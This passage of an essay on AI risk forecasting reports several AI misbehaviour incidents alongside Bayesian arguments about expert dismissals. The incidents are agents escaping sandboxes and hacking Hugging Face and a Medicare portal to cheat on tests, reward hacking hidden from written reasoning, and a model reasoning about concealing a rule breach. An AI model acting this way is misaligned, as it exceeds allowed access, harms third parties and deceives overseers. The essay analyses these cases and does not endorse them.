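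| Marcus, 2022: in 2029 AI will still fail at least three of five tests, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen | Elon Musk, who expected human-level AI by then | Not yet settled |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024: companies will invest $520 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026 | Many readers, who thought his dates far too early | They were on course to invest $650–700 billion |

Marcus was right about the models he tested, but Pinker was wrong about their successors. Still, GPT-4's success doesn't prove that greater size alone was enough, because its training also differed from GPT-3's.

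Pinker made his 2023 remark after observing that chatbots couldn't tell that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He doubted only that they would improve exponentially, a weaker claim than Alexander suggests. But METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months.

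Alexander chose these statements to win an argument with Pinker, so they aren't a fair sample of what critics have predicted. The 2022 forecasting tournament is better evidence, and most forecasters there also underestimated AI, including its results at the mathematical olympiad.

In autumn 2026 AI solved problems far harder than those in olympiads. Alexander mentions that an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

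On 26 October, OpenAI had also released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof that a computer had checked. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the puzzle of finding out whether any setting of a row of switches meets every condition on a list. Each condition names three switches and requires at least one of them to be in a given position. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings to try, so each extra switch doubles the work. According to the hypothesis, cleverer methods could slow this growth, but it would remain exponential. For some fixed number c above zero, every method would need at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

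Researchers had relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard, so their arguments assumed that no such method existed. They handled the uncertainty better than Millikan did when he said that nobody could do titanic physical damage, because they called their belief a hypothesis and stated what depended on it.

These results refute the view that language models would never do original mathematics. They are weaker evidence about work that a computer can't check step by step. Because proofs don't require a laboratory, the results also don't test Pinker's point about experiments.

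Some people who expected rapid progress have also predicted near-term details well. Matthews reports that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both follow AI risk closely, made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025. Their main mistake was to greatly underestimate how much AI companies would earn. But Matthews picked forecasters he already trusted.

### Predictions about how AI would behave

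Several researchers predicted specific kinds of misbehaviour long before anyone had built a system capable of much harm.

| Prediction | Who disagreed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Omohundro, 2008: without careful design, even a chess-playing robot will try to break into other machines and acquire resources | Pinker in 2018 and LeCun in 2019, who argued that AI has no evolved drive to dominate | In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers while working on tasks they had been given |
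| Nick Bostrom, 2014: an AI system might behave well only until it is strong enough to resist correction | Pinker and LeCun, for the same reason | Models have hidden cheating and rule-breaking, but no known model has waited for a chance to seize control |
| Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, 2016: systems will find ways to score well without doing the job | Hardly anyone | It happens regularly |

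The 2016 prediction was the most likely to prove right, because some systems already behaved that way. In a boat-racing game, one of OpenAI's programs had learned to circle a lagoon, hitting targets for points, instead of finishing the race. Amodei and his colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that was rewarded for seeing no mess and so switched off its camera.

Developers now call this reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an example of how training can make it harder to detect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of cheating. In one small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less common during the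 run, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The training rewarded reasoning that didn't mention cheating, and the model produced more of it. It could have done this without intending to deceive anyone, but a developer who read only the reasoning would have thought that cheating was declining.

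Google did not use this run to make any model it released. Dragan and Popa (2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

A forum post, *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, describes something closer to deliberate deception by an earlier Google model. The model's written reasoning identified a rule it had been given and a way to comply. The model then broke the rule, and its reasoning discussed how to hide this from the user. A single example doesn't show how often this happens.

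### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

The most serious known case took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents, AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, in separate closed environments known as sandboxes. The agents got out and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and a contractor for Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), the agents were trying to cheat on their test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face to get the answers. In late May, an OpenAI team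 had seen an agent using a message board, but the company missed that chance and later ones to catch the activity.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training on 18 August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident as evidence of growing risk. The company paused the training and testing of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors found that a research model had gained limited internet access.

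OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the changes the company had made since July. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises them. The company had learned that sandboxes alone couldn't contain highly capable models. It now trains such models without live internet access, monitors everything they do during research, and has teams of models test the barriers. If a model reaches the internet, the system automatically pauses its work and alerts security staff. OpenAI doesn't claim its sandboxes are impossible to breach.

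A third case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach became public in September, but *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) dates it to the early morning of 19 June. OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government health agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public files, as *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also reported. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

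People were slow to respond. OpenAI noted the breach internally by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It waited until 10 September to tell the Australian agency that runs Medicare, and did so by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days later.

### Two readings of the same incidents

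Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has long warned about AI, called the Hugging Face attack "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels than he had thought possible (thezvi, 2026, *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*).

Others see the incidents as ordinary security failures. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its agents had escaped containment more than 80 times. In its complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, the state alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

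Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, goes further and blames the people who warn of extinction for AI companies' neglect of basic security. By his account, they define superintelligence as AI that can get past any security control. That definition makes security seem pointless, so the only remaining hope is alignment, which means giving AI goals that people would approve of. He quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote that anyone hoping to contain such systems through human ingenuity would "have a bad time".

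OpenAI's reforms partly support Korman, since many of them are conventional measures such as network barriers and monitoring. But his description doesn't fit everyone who worries about AI. Redwood Research works on containing models that may have bad goals, and one of its contractors helped investigate the attack. California instead attributes the poor security to OpenAI putting growth and speed ahead of safety.

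Jerry Kaplan, who earned a doctorate in AI in 1979 and teaches at Stanford, shares Korman's view that the real dangers are more mundane. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, though he thinks agents are different. He wants the public to focus on near-term problems such as cybersecurity and product liability. He calls it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and rise up. Few of the researchers who warn of catastrophe expect this. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, doesn't need to be conscious or resentful to break into other machines.

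Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them attacked another company when nobody had asked them to. They most likely did so because getting the answers would have raised their scores, which fits the predictions of 2008 and 2016. The July attack weakens Pinker's 2018 argument that sensible engineers would test a system before giving it control, because it happened during a test. In his favour, OpenAI hadn't released the models or put them in charge of anything.

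### Predictions by worried people that failed

People who worry about AI have often expected superhuman intelligence too soon. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build a machine far more intelligent than any human by the end of the century. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon afterwards. That period ended in 2023, although he also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030. Around 2001 the institute Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded expected to build a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In April 2024 Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years, which also proved too early.

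Good and Vinge were right that machine intelligence would become a serious matter but wrong about when, as Amalrik and Collins were about the collapse of the Soviet Union. The long delays also gave people time to prepare, which the forecasts had ruled out. These failures count against trusting today's short AI timelines just because the forecasters foresaw the importance of AI.

The Extropians were a 1990s movement of technological optimists who hoped that technology would soon defeat ageing and greatly increase human intelligence. Some revered cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival. Ageing still kills people, and nobody has revived a frozen body. Matthews cites Maxwell Tabarrok's account of their record as an example of speculative reasoning about the future going badly wrong. Most Extropians did not predict disaster, but Yudkowsky and Bostrom both took part in their discussions.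 Their record is therefore a reason to distrust this kind of reasoning, even though it happened to work much better for AI than for ageing.

Some early fears of misuse also look exaggerated. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce false or abusive text. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone can now download far more powerful models. The delay did little harm, however, and OpenAI had presented it partly as practice for more dangerous systems.

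Many early writers on AI risk also expected no warning incidents. They thought AI would go from apparently harmless to unstoppable so quickly that the first serious failure would be the last. The incidents of 2026 count heavily against the strong version of this belief. Companies replace their models every few months, so a model has little time to wait for a better moment to act. Models are also much better at some tasks than others, so one may attempt something it can't finish or hide.

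Bostrom's version of the belief has held up better. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a future in which early AI systems cause accidents, developers fix them, and everyone concludes that smarter systems are safer. The danger comes later, from a system intelligent enough to behave well while people are watching. In that case, fewer incidents would be reassuring only if developers could also tell that models weren't hiding more of what they did.

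That is already a practical problem. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The simplest explanation is that the companies trained them better. Google's experiment is a reason to check that explanation by examining the models' work as well as their written reasoning.

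### From correct predictions to catastrophe

A correct forecast of what AI can do removes one reason to dismiss catastrophe, the belief that AI will never be powerful enough to cause one, but it isn't a reason to expect harm. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that computers would match human intelligence by 2029, and he expects the result to be wonderful. If AI reaches that level by then, his forecast of its capabilities will have been as accurate as those of people who expect AI to kill everyone.

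Correct forecasts of misbehaviour are more relevant, because the argument for catastrophe depends on AI doing things its developers didn't intend. LeCun and Pinker were too quick to infer that a system with no urge to dominate wouldn't break into other people's computers. But Korman and Kaplan can accept everything that happened in 2026 and still reject the prediction of extinction. They disagree with Mowshowitz about whether the same behaviour would become unmanageable in more capable systems, and no incident has tested this yet.

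An experiment described in a forum post, *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, bears on a small part of that question. Researchers trained models to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm. The models' rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28 to 78 per cent. After training only on tasks with no oversight, the rate of successful cheating that required evading oversight rose from 23 to 50 per cent. This suggests that a habit learned where little is at stake can spread to more dangerous situations. However, the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which makes such spreading easier, and the researchers had deliberately trained the models to cheat.

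Catastrophe also requires that people can't recover. They could recover after each of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI stopped its training runs, and Australia took the Medicare portal offline. Those recoveries are evidence about the models of 2026, which left traces investigators could follow. The Medicare breach still went unnoticed for almost eight weeks, and a delay that long would matter much more with a system that could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

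## How much past dismissals should change the odds for AI

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how far an expert's dismissal of a scenario should lower someone's estimate of how likely it is. The history of mistaken dismissals affects one number in that calculation, how often experts dismiss scenarios that do happen.

### The effect of a dismissal

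Suppose each of 1,000 scenarios has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and experts dismiss 95 per cent of the ones that never happen. About 900 won't happen, and experts dismiss 855 of those. If they also dismiss 20 of the 100 that will happen, then 20 of the 875 dismissed scenarios come true, or 2.3 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for experts who dismiss more of the scenarios that will happen. The likelihood ratio is the chance that experts dismiss a scenario that will happen, divided by the chance that they dismiss one that won't.

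| Share of real dangers that experts dismiss | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after a dismissal | Estimate if experts take the scenario seriously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.21 | 2.3% | 64% |
| 60% | 0.63 | 6.6% | 47% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 9.5% | 18% |

Someone who reads about Rutherford, the Federal Reserve and the Shah might move from the first row to the second or third. A dismissal would then lower their estimate by less, but it would not raise the estimate above the original 10 per cent unless experts dismissed real dangers more often than imaginary ones. The history can therefore make dismissal weaker evidence against a scenario without making it evidence that the scenario will happen.

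A list of famous mistakes can't show how much an expert dismissal should change the odds, because it leaves out the disasters that experts expected. In 2004, for example, officials rehearsed for a hurricane flooding New Orleans, a year before it happened. Tetlock's study of political experts allows a rough estimate. Outcomes the experts had all but ruled out happened 15 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for outcomes picked at random. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.35. A dismissal that reliable would cut an estimate of 10 per cent to 3.8 per cent, although Tetlock's experts were judging much more ordinary events.

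The number of experts matters only if they reached their views independently. In the middle row, five independent dismissals would lower the estimate from 10 per cent to 1.1 per cent. If four of the five experts copied the first, the estimate should fall only to 6.6 per cent, the same as after one dismissal.

A dismissal is also weak evidence if the expert would have made it whatever the facts were. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers admits that until recently he rejected the danger for the reasons that first come to mind, without knowing the usual replies. In January 2025, his main argument was that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. Gowers is an eminent mathematician, but by his own account his scepticism was weak evidence about the risk. He is still undecided.

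### When the argument behind a tiny probability is wrong

Some experts give a probability so small that it seems to settle the matter. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only as good as the argument behind it. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

An expert's calculation gives only the chance of catastrophe if the expert's argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent. The total risk is then about eleven in a million, of which ten in a million comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

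One in a thousand is a fairly low estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. A calculation can also be correct but rest on a poor model. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7. Sometimes the underlying theory is incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

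Physicists who assessed a particle collider on Long Island in 1999 put the chance that it would destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in it after the collider had been running for five years. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have survived to observe its destruction. After correcting this, Tegmark and Bostrom estimated a lower risk, of less than one in a trillion per year.

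That outcome shows the method's weak point, which is the risk that remains if the argument fails. Nobody knows this number, and a pessimist can make the total high by choosing a large one. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that physicists have misunderstood something is certainly larger than that, but such a mistake wouldn't mean that the collider is likely to destroy the Earth. Mangano and a colleague also gave three separate reasons for thinking it safe, so a mistake in one would not affect the other two.

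Applied to AI, the formula mostly affects extreme estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million. If there is a 1 per cent chance that their reasoning is badly wrong, and the risk would then be 1 per cent, the total risk is about one in 10,000, a hundred times their median. Someone who already thinks the chance is 10 per cent has no reason to raise it, because the correction is too small to matter. Very high estimates, such as Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9 per cent, should come down, because they require an argument that has almost no chance of being wrong.

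### The record of failed prophecies

The political scientist John Mueller (2026) argues the opposite in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. He thinks AI is just the latest subject for people who are always alarmed about something. Soon after the Second World War, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of everything people call life was close and could not be evaded. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, said the world was moving towards a nuclear war and he didn't believe anything could prevent it. The Cold War ended with almost no direct fighting between the great powers.

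Laplace's rule of succession can estimate the chance that a prophecy will come true when the record of past prophecies is the only evidence. If n prophecies have all failed, the rule gives the next one a 1 in n + 2 chance. After fifty failures that chance would be about 2 per cent, and it would take 998 failures to lower it to one in a thousand. The rule assumes that the prophecies are alike and independent, which they aren't, since many people made the same prediction about nuclear war. Even at face value, the record supports a low starting estimate for AI catastrophe but not a negligible one.

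Scott Alexander's first reply, in his 2024 Astral Codex Ten post about fears of coffee, was that a failed warning gives almost no information if someone went looking for it, though one picked at random would give a little. He also noted that most of the usual examples, such as overpopulation, were never predictions that everyone would die, and that people have correctly foreseen mass deaths, as in the Second World War. These points work against anyone who offers one or two old scares as proof, but less well against Mueller, whose examples, though also hand-picked, are at least all warnings of a war that would end civilisation.

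Alexander's later reply is stronger. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, he imagines a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor says 100 milligrams might be unsafe, and the patient takes it without harm. The same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor was never wrong, because he said only that each dose might be unsafe.

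The more confident a warning was, the more trust the person who gave it should lose after a false alarm. Suppose a reader gives equal odds to two theories, one that every step carries a 2 per cent risk and one that no step carries any. After three safe steps, the reader's confidence in the 2 per cent theory should fall only from 50 to 48.5 per cent. If that theory had put the risk at 90 per cent per step, confidence in it should fall to about 0.1 per cent. Mueller jokes that if people are still here in ten years, those who gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction will claim to have been 90 per cent right. They would have a point, but they should still lose a little credibility. A reader who began with equal confidence in them and in a sceptic who put the chance near zero should then favour the sceptic by 53 to 47.

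Alexander accepts that someone who warns before every American election that the winner will abolish democracy can't use the doctor's excuse, because the danger doesn't automatically grow from one election to the next. He thinks AI is like the drug, since each generation of models is more powerful than the last. He is right that models are becoming more powerful, and the attacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026 confirmed his expectation that AI would eventually be able to hack important systems. But every drug is poisonous at some dose, whereas nobody has shown that AI must become catastrophic at some level of ability. Developers might learn to control it as it improves.

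Failed prophecies of extinction are also weak evidence that the risk was low, because no observer can look back on their own extinction. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction illustrates this problem. If half of 1,000 inhabited planets destroyed themselves, historians on each of the other 500 would find that every prophecy of extinction had failed, just as they would if the danger had never existed. The problem applies only to disasters that leave nobody behind. People would remember a nuclear war that killed half of humanity, or a permanent loss of control to AI, so the absence of such events from history does count in Mueller's favour.

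Even after these replies, the failed prophecies are a good reason to distrust anyone who gives a confident date for disaster, and to distrust forecasts that, like Paul Ehrlich's, extend a trend without asking how people will respond to it. The historian Henry Adams made a similar mistake in the 1900s, when he extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and concluded that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

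### Is AI like the older cases?

Both historical arguments depend on AI catastrophe being similar to the cases on their list. It looks unlikely when grouped with every prophecy of the end of civilisation. It looks more serious when grouped with warnings from people who were building the thing they feared, but there are too few of those warnings to work out how often they prove right. The review that found only four genuine false alarms among 88 alleged ones dealt mostly with chemicals, food and medicine, so it is not much help either.

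Experts' views may depend on which past cases they have in mind. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute over whether human-level AI would transform society depends less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can predict, and what path technologies usually follow. If so, AI researchers' dismissals and warnings both contain less technical information than they appear to. Technical knowledge must still matter, since it helps people judge whether a particular method of controlling AI will work.

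The comparison also fails if experts aren't dismissing the scenario. Between 38 and 51 per cent of the AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Others, such as Yann LeCun, think the idea is ridiculous. Because the profession is divided, its case falls between the last two columns of the table at the start of this section. The last column shows large increases because it assumes that experts take only 5 per cent of imaginary dangers seriously. That may be wrong for AI, since people who expect it to be extremely powerful are more likely to go into the field. If AI experts take 80 per cent of real dangers and 50 per cent of imaginary ones seriously, their concern raises a 10 per cent estimate to only 15 per cent.

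It also matters which claims an expert is qualified to judge. Marcus (2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*) defends Jacob Coxon against personal attacks and accepts that Coxon can report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but says that some of his other claims are speculative or outside his expertise. By the same standard, a psychologist or programmer who dismisses the danger may also be speaking outside their expertise.

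The main difference between an AI catastrophe and most of the older cases is that an AI catastrophe has no precedent. Asteroid impacts and banking panics had happened many times before. Szilard's chain reaction had not, but he could test it in a laboratory without causing the disaster he feared. Researchers can test some of the behaviour that might lead to an AI catastrophe, but not the whole sequence of events.

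### Pinker's objection to the numbers

Steven Pinker wrote in 2018 that because nobody can rerun history thousands of times and count the outcomes, a probability of catastrophe such as 0.01 or 0.001 is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". He added that these figures tend to be too high, because frightening events come easily to mind and people who predict disaster seem serious and responsible. Geoffrey Hinton has given Pinker some support. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton once attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI to mood, and said that he was "mildly depressed".

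The dispute revived after Evan Hubinger gave an estimate of more than 10 per cent in September 2026. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) complained that the public takes a senior researcher's percentage as a measurement, although no data or tested model supports it. He wants researchers to explain the danger without a number. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction at one in five and at one in three. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) reports that Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent was "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

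Pinker is right that these figures express personal confidence, but so does any probability for a single event, and some people's confidence is much better founded than others'. The philosopher Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather damaged its rubber seals. NASA's managers told the inquiry that they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch. The engineers the physicist Richard Feynman asked put the risk at about 1 in 100. Nobody had many launches to go by, yet the engineers were far closer. The shuttle eventually flew 135 times, and two flights ended in disaster.

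This doesn't fully answer Pinker, because the engineers knew the parts they were judging and later flights tested their estimate. A new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, aims to provide a similar test for AI by having AI systems forecast harms of many sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Researchers can check the forecasts of small harms to learn something about how far to trust the forecasts of larger ones. According to Harford, the forecast chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity is below 0.5 per cent by 2030 and below 5 per cent by 2050. The method depends on large disasters resembling small ones, which they wouldn't if the main danger came from a system that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped.

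The best answer to Pinker is that governments still have to decide how much to spend on preventing AI catastrophe, even if they refuse to put a number on the risk. A government that spends nothing is acting as though the risk were too small to justify any spending. To check whether that is sensible, it only has to judge whether the probability is above or below the level at which a precaution would be worth its cost, and a rough estimate is often enough.

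### When a small probability justifies a cost

Price summarises the principle as "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Hospitals admit many patients with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one who is having a heart attack would be much worse. He therefore thinks people who want to set AI risk aside should have to meet a much higher standard of proof than people who want to investigate it.

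Taking a risk seriously is cheap, but some precautions are not. If a catastrophe would cause a loss L, and a precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk, the precaution is worth its cost when the probability of catastrophe is above

C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people and that a government values each life at $1 million, so that L is $8,000 trillion. Here are two invented precautions:

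| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worthwhile if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| More safety research and monitoring | $10 billion | 1% | 1 in 8,000 |
| A long halt to advanced AI | $10 trillion | 10% | 1 in 80 |

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, or about 1 in 260, and the domain experts' was 3 per cent. On these figures, both groups should support the research, which is the less expensive precaution, even though their estimates differ by a factor of about eight. Only the experts should also support the halt.

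The hardest number to estimate is usually r, the reduction in risk. Gowers has joined the advisory panel of a new institute that aims to get mathematicians working on AI safety. He calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody knows whether such an institute could achieve even a thousandth of that reduction. A thousandth would still save about 8,000 lives on average, a good return for a small organisation.

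Critics of this reasoning say it can justify anything. If L includes all the people who might live in future, it becomes so large that even a one in a trillion chance seems to justify enormous sacrifices. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising an astronomically large reward. Price replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because many leading researchers think the probability is far from tiny. That is a good reply for anyone who trusts those researchers. Ord and colleagues add that if an act has no plausible way of causing a disaster, such as dropping a pencil, not doing it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out.

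Precautions can also be dangerous. Pinker points out that fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" drove the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to prevent a nuclear attack. He also worries that people who think humanity is doomed will stop trying to solve problems such as climate change. Price's higher standard of proof for sceptics is therefore reasonable when the proposal is to study AI or test it more carefully, but much less so when the proposal could itself start a war, as an attack on a rival country's data centres might.

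### Preparing without agreeing on the odds

Harford doubts that people would know what to do even if they had an accurate probability. He recalls a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to what form the computers would take. The company could have forecast demand perfectly and still not have foreseen laptops. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5 per cent still has to decide whether to protect against engineered viruses, cyberattacks or AI systems that deceive their developers.

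In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) propose relying on a broad range of defences. They chart views about AI on two axes, one for how seriously people take its power to transform society and one for how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI executives, and some of their fiercest critics, expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. People in the opposite corner want to protect existing institutions from AI. Kapoor and colleagues take both AI's power and the obstacles seriously, and think few others do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change.

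They consider alignment only one part of the defence, and call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that making a few companies' models safe will be enough. Resilience is already a practical need. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American critical infrastructure is coming to depend on AI faster than anyone can protect it against the risks.

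Resilience makes sense even when people can't agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe, because much of it is useful even if no such catastrophe ever threatens. Hospitals that can work without their computers would also cope better with an ordinary cyberattack, and systems for detecting new viruses would help in a natural pandemic. In the formula, these other benefits offset part of the cost, so the precautions are worthwhile at a lower probability of catastrophe.

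Resilience depends on having time to recover, and Kapoor and colleagues disagree most with people like Hubinger about whether there would be time. If AI could improve itself quickly, it might move too fast for the human institutions that Kapoor and colleagues expect to slow it down. They have begun testing for this possibility, and in their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended AI research. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models, and success by the agents would weaken the case for relying mainly on resilience. Resilience also can't help after extinction, and it might not help people who had permanently lost control of AI, so it can reduce the need for precautions that work in advance but can't replace them.
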